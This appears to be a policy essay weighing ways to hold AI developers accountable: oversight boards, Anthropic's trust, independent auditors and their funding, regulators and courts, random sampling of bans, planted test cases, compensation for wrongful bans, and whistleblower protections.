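Finance has a longer record of self-regulation. In RAND's *How Can Platforms Deal with Toxic Content?* (2023), the economist James Marrone writes that before the 2008 crisis, American officials trusted self-regulatory organisations, such as stock exchanges, to manage the risks of new financial products. The organisations failed, although they had legal authority that the tech industry's self-regulatory bodies lack. Marrone adds that fringe websites refuse to join self-regulatory schemes. The comparison is a little unfair to self-regulation, because the officials who relied on those organisations also misjudged the risks.

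Amodei himself no longer thinks pledges are enough. In the same essay, he asks for laws that would let the government block a release.

### A board with binding powers

In July Yoshino and Lemos, who both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, proposed that AI developers create something similar. The company couldn't take back the board's funding. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and could be removed only for cause. They would judge the company's decisions against standards it can't change for convenience, such as a charter or international human rights law, and publish their reasons. The company would have to obey the board's binding decisions and respond publicly to its advice.

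The best argument for such a board is that a company may obey it even when doing so could hurt its business. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Yoshino describes how the board ordered Meta to remove a speech by Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, because it considered the speech an incitement to violence (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino 2026). The board's members feared that he would throw Facebook out of the country in response. Meta disagreed with the ruling but removed the speech. This is good evidence that a binding promise can hold, though losing Cambodia would probably hurt Meta less than a long delay to a major model would hurt an AI developer.

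Anthropic already has a body with real power, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust's design includes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time.

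Later evidence mostly supports the criticism. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that in early October the agreement still wasn't public and one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. The trust and the shareholders had each chosen three of the remaining six directors, with the chief executive breaking ties, so the trust had no majority until it filled the seat.

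Later that month, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust will still elect most of the directors, but a company owned by the founders will get 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when enough of the staff side with it. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) add that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

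The trust also differs from the proposed AI oversight board. It chooses directors but doesn't rule on particular releases or publish reasons, as the board could. For police referrals, for instance, the board could review a few difficult cases each year, with the names removed, and recommend a clearer threshold.

A board that a company creates for itself has other weaknesses. The company decides what the board may review, and having a board may make the company look more accountable than it is. Yoshino replies that he has seen no evidence of the Oversight Board slowing down regulation, and that the board should be compared with having no board. That is a fair defence of an existing board, but a weaker reason to choose a board over a law.

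He also concedes that the board has had more influence through its recommendations than through its binding rulings, many of which corrected obvious mistakes. So the binding power that distinguishes his proposal may be its less useful part, although a company might take advice more seriously from a body that can also give orders.

The biggest obstacle may be getting companies to agree to a board. Klonick, a law professor who studied the creation of Meta's board, says TikTok and some people at YouTube considered having boards, but companies saw no need because their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's. Others told Yoshino they could read his board's published decisions for free. He now thinks several companies should have paid for the board from the start, and he fears that AI developers will act only after a very large crisis. No developer seems to have set up such a board, even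 after the Tumbler Ridge killings and the Hugging Face break-in.

### Auditors, and who pays them

An auditor can read records that a company has good reason to keep secret and tell the public whether the company's claims are true. The White House accord relies heavily on this idea, but Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or leave the worst risks out of the audit's scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' work.

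Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so strict qualifications would probably bring it business. But in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and face outside supervision. They go further than she does on financial conflicts, warning that an auditor may hope for more work even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have some stake in the rules too.

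The best evidence on payment comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied auditors who measured industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but 59% actually did.

The researchers then tested a different system in a randomised trial with 473 plants, which 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, describes as follows:

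1. In 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random.
2. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of their reports.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

The auditors in the trial became more truthful, but the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a claim that a model is safe, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Without a comparable way to measure model safety, paying AI auditors from a central fund would make them more independent but wouldn't reveal which of them were right.

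American lawmakers have mostly kept the old model, in which companies pay the people who check them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several plans in which a government would license private verifiers, but developers would typically choose and pay them. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer who misjudged the risk would lose its own money. That should work well for ordinary accidents, but a catastrophe would exhaust the insurer's capital as well as the developer's.

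An auditor also needs access suited to the question it is investigating. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that METR and its colleagues could investigate only seven agreed questions at OpenAI and couldn't query the main model involved. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to a model's internal workings. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups, but internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer for the model's real one.

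Those two tests used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a system like Claude. But they suggest that the debate should be about what access each kind of audit needs, rather than about "full access". An auditor mainly needs the case files to check bans, but may need to look inside a model to check whether the company is hiding what the model does.

Someone also has to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the body that oversees American accounting firms. They estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, so strict rules could leave too few auditors. They also concede that nobody can yet carry out the audits that would rule out serious deception by the company, the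 most demanding kind they describe, so even a good auditor has to take some of what the company says on trust.

### A public regulator or a court

Only a law can bind an unwilling company. Courts can also obtain evidence that a company wants to keep secret, such as the Tumbler Ridge chat logs, and evidence that it doesn't have, such as the live testimony in the two businessmen's delisting case.

Amodei wants mandatory outside testing for models above a certain size, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and the automation of AI research. The government could then block a model that poses unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Under a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, a judge would make the final decision. If a licensed verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a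 court to stop its release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill.

Critics of regulation have a point about delay. The Google Spain case took more than four years to reach a ruling on two links, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time. Government agencies may also lack expertise. The same opinion piece defends private verifiers on the grounds that adequate tests don't exist yet and must be developed quickly, which an agency might struggle to do.

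Over-caution is a serious risk too. Officials can expect a scandal if they approve a dangerous product, but they rarely hear from the people a delayed product would have helped. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, partly because regulators assume that most drugs don't work and many are unsafe. A regulator bears little of D, the cost of delay, so it may hold back a model that has only a tiny chance of causing harm.

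Yet regulators have often done too little about platforms. The British data protection regulator agreed with two people whose requests Google had refused, then closed their cases while the links were still up. AI rules have similar gaps. According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger California's reporting duty because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

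Public bodies can be secretive too. The Next Web reports that the White House changed a planned 90-day mandatory review of new models to a 30-day voluntary one. Semafor reports that the White House then decided not to publish the framework for these reviews, and quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calling the approach "arbitrary and burdensome". A company can't easily follow criteria it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them fairly.

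Delay matters much less when the company can act first and a court can correct it later. That works for bans, but not for releasing a model that people can download and keep. For those releases, a regulator could have a short, fixed period to object, extendable only with a court's approval. The developer would then know the longest delay it faced, and the public would get a check before the release.

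### Which tool suits which decision?

Whoever has the last word still needs a way to find mistakes. The platform record suggests several tools, most of which work well for some AI decisions and badly for others.

| Tool | Suits best | Suits badly |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of reasons | Bans | Police referrals still under investigation |
| Outside review, with a duty to hand over the evidence | Bans | Referrals the user doesn't know about |
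| Random re-examination | Bans and referrals | Releases, which are too few |
| Planted test cases | Refusals and missed threats | Rare abuse that testers can't imitate |
| Payments for mistakes in both directions | Bans | Catastrophes too large for the company to pay for |
| Protected channels for staff and testers | Releases and internal use of models | Routine bans by software |

A useful statement of reasons for a ban would include the rule, the conversation or behaviour that broke it, and whether a person had reviewed the case. Someone banned for living in an unsupported country needs to make a different appeal from someone whose crime novel was mistaken for a murder plot. A developer may reasonably hide how it caught a user trying to build a weapon, since the details would help others avoid detection, but it could still give an outside reviewer the full record.

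The duty to hand over that record is crucial, because users who win by default under the EU's system gain very little. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. For bans, this could mean automatically restoring the account in ordinary cases. When the alleged offence is dangerous, such as planning a bombing, fining the company would be safer, because the user shouldn't get the account back just because the company lost a file.

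### Re-examining 1,000 bans

Reviews that begin with a complaint can't reveal how often a developer is wrong. A random sample can. Suppose an outside body picks 1,000 bans at random, whether or not the users appealed, and finds that 50 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 50 / 1,000, or 5%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. Applied to Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, that would mean between about 410,000 and 730,000 wrongly banned accounts. Anthropic's appeal figures were compatible with anything from 0.37% to 10.6%, and a larger number of appeals wouldn't have narrowed that range.

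At half an hour per case, reviewing a sample of 1,000 cases would take only 500 hours, or about three months' work for one person. But a sample of all bans may contain very few of the most serious ones. If 1% of bans concern violence, the sample will include only about ten of them, so the reviewers should draw a separate sample of violence-related bans.

The reviewers' own accuracy also needs checking. If 1% of bans were wrong, but reviewers also wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, they would report about 50 errors per 1,000 bans when only 10 were real. Having two people judge each case independently would show how often reviewers disagree, although both could still misread the rule in the same way.

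OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals in one quarter, few enough for a reviewer to read them all. The reviewer should also read cases that staff escalated but managers decided not to refer. Van Rootselaar's was one such case in June 2025, and no one outside OpenAI looked at the decision until after the killings.

### Looking for what the company missed

Random sampling works badly for threats the software never flagged. In the earlier example, one user in a million was planning an attack, so a sample of 1,000 unflagged users would almost certainly include no attackers. Planted test cases would work better. Testers could open ordinary-looking accounts and write some conversations that resemble real planning and others in which a novelist or historian asks innocent questions. If the company caught 90 of 100 planted threats, its estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a margin of about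 six points. The innocent conversations would show how often it wrongly refused, banned or reported people.

This test is a safer version of the old Dutch one, in which providers removed a nineteenth-century text. It would need an independent official ready to intercept a referral before police visit a tester's home, and the company's reviewers mustn't know which accounts belong to testers. Brundage and colleagues note that special treatment would undermine tests of a company's defences against abuse, and they want legal protection for researchers who have to break a company's terms to run them.

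Even then, the testers can imitate only behaviour they have thought of, so a high detection rate wouldn't prove that the company can catch an unfamiliar kind of attacker.

### Paying for mistakes in both directions

Finding a developer's mistakes does little good if the developer loses little by making them. If lawsuits raise its loss from missing a dangerous user to 1,000 times its loss from wrongly banning a harmless one, it has reason to ban anyone it thinks has more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and many more harmless people lose their accounts.

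Compensating wrongly banned users would make the developer less quick to ban. If one wronged user in ten appeals and wins, a payment of 240 raises the average cost of a wrong ban from 1 to 25. With a missed threat still costing 1,000, the developer would ban when the probability of a real threat exceeded 25 / 1,025, or about 2.4%. It would still act on fairly weak evidence, which seems right if the danger is real, but it would have some reason to read the conversation first. The Dutch laboratory experiment with mazes had a similar result when platforms had to pay for wrong removals.

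Compensation is harder to design for referrals to the police, because people who never learn they were reported can't claim it. A rule that made companies compensate every innocent person the police visited might also deter a company from making a report that would have saved lives. It would be safer to penalise careless referrals, such as those that leave out the chatbot's half of the conversation.

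### Protecting people who speak up

The best source of evidence about a developer's releases and internal models is often someone who already works there. An auditor may not know that a worrying test result exists, and a random sample of records could easily miss it, but the engineer who ran the test knows where to look. In an open letter that Computer Weekly reported, AI company staff asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that employees should use this process first once it existed, but wanted to keep the right to go public until then.

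Letting people report confidentially to a named outside body is reasonable for the companies too, because that body can keep a trade secret that a newspaper might print. Anthropic's agreement to let staff share confidential information with METR is a start, but it covers only one investigation. A permanent channel would need to protect outside testers as well as employees, and the company shouldn't be able to close it over reports it dislikes.
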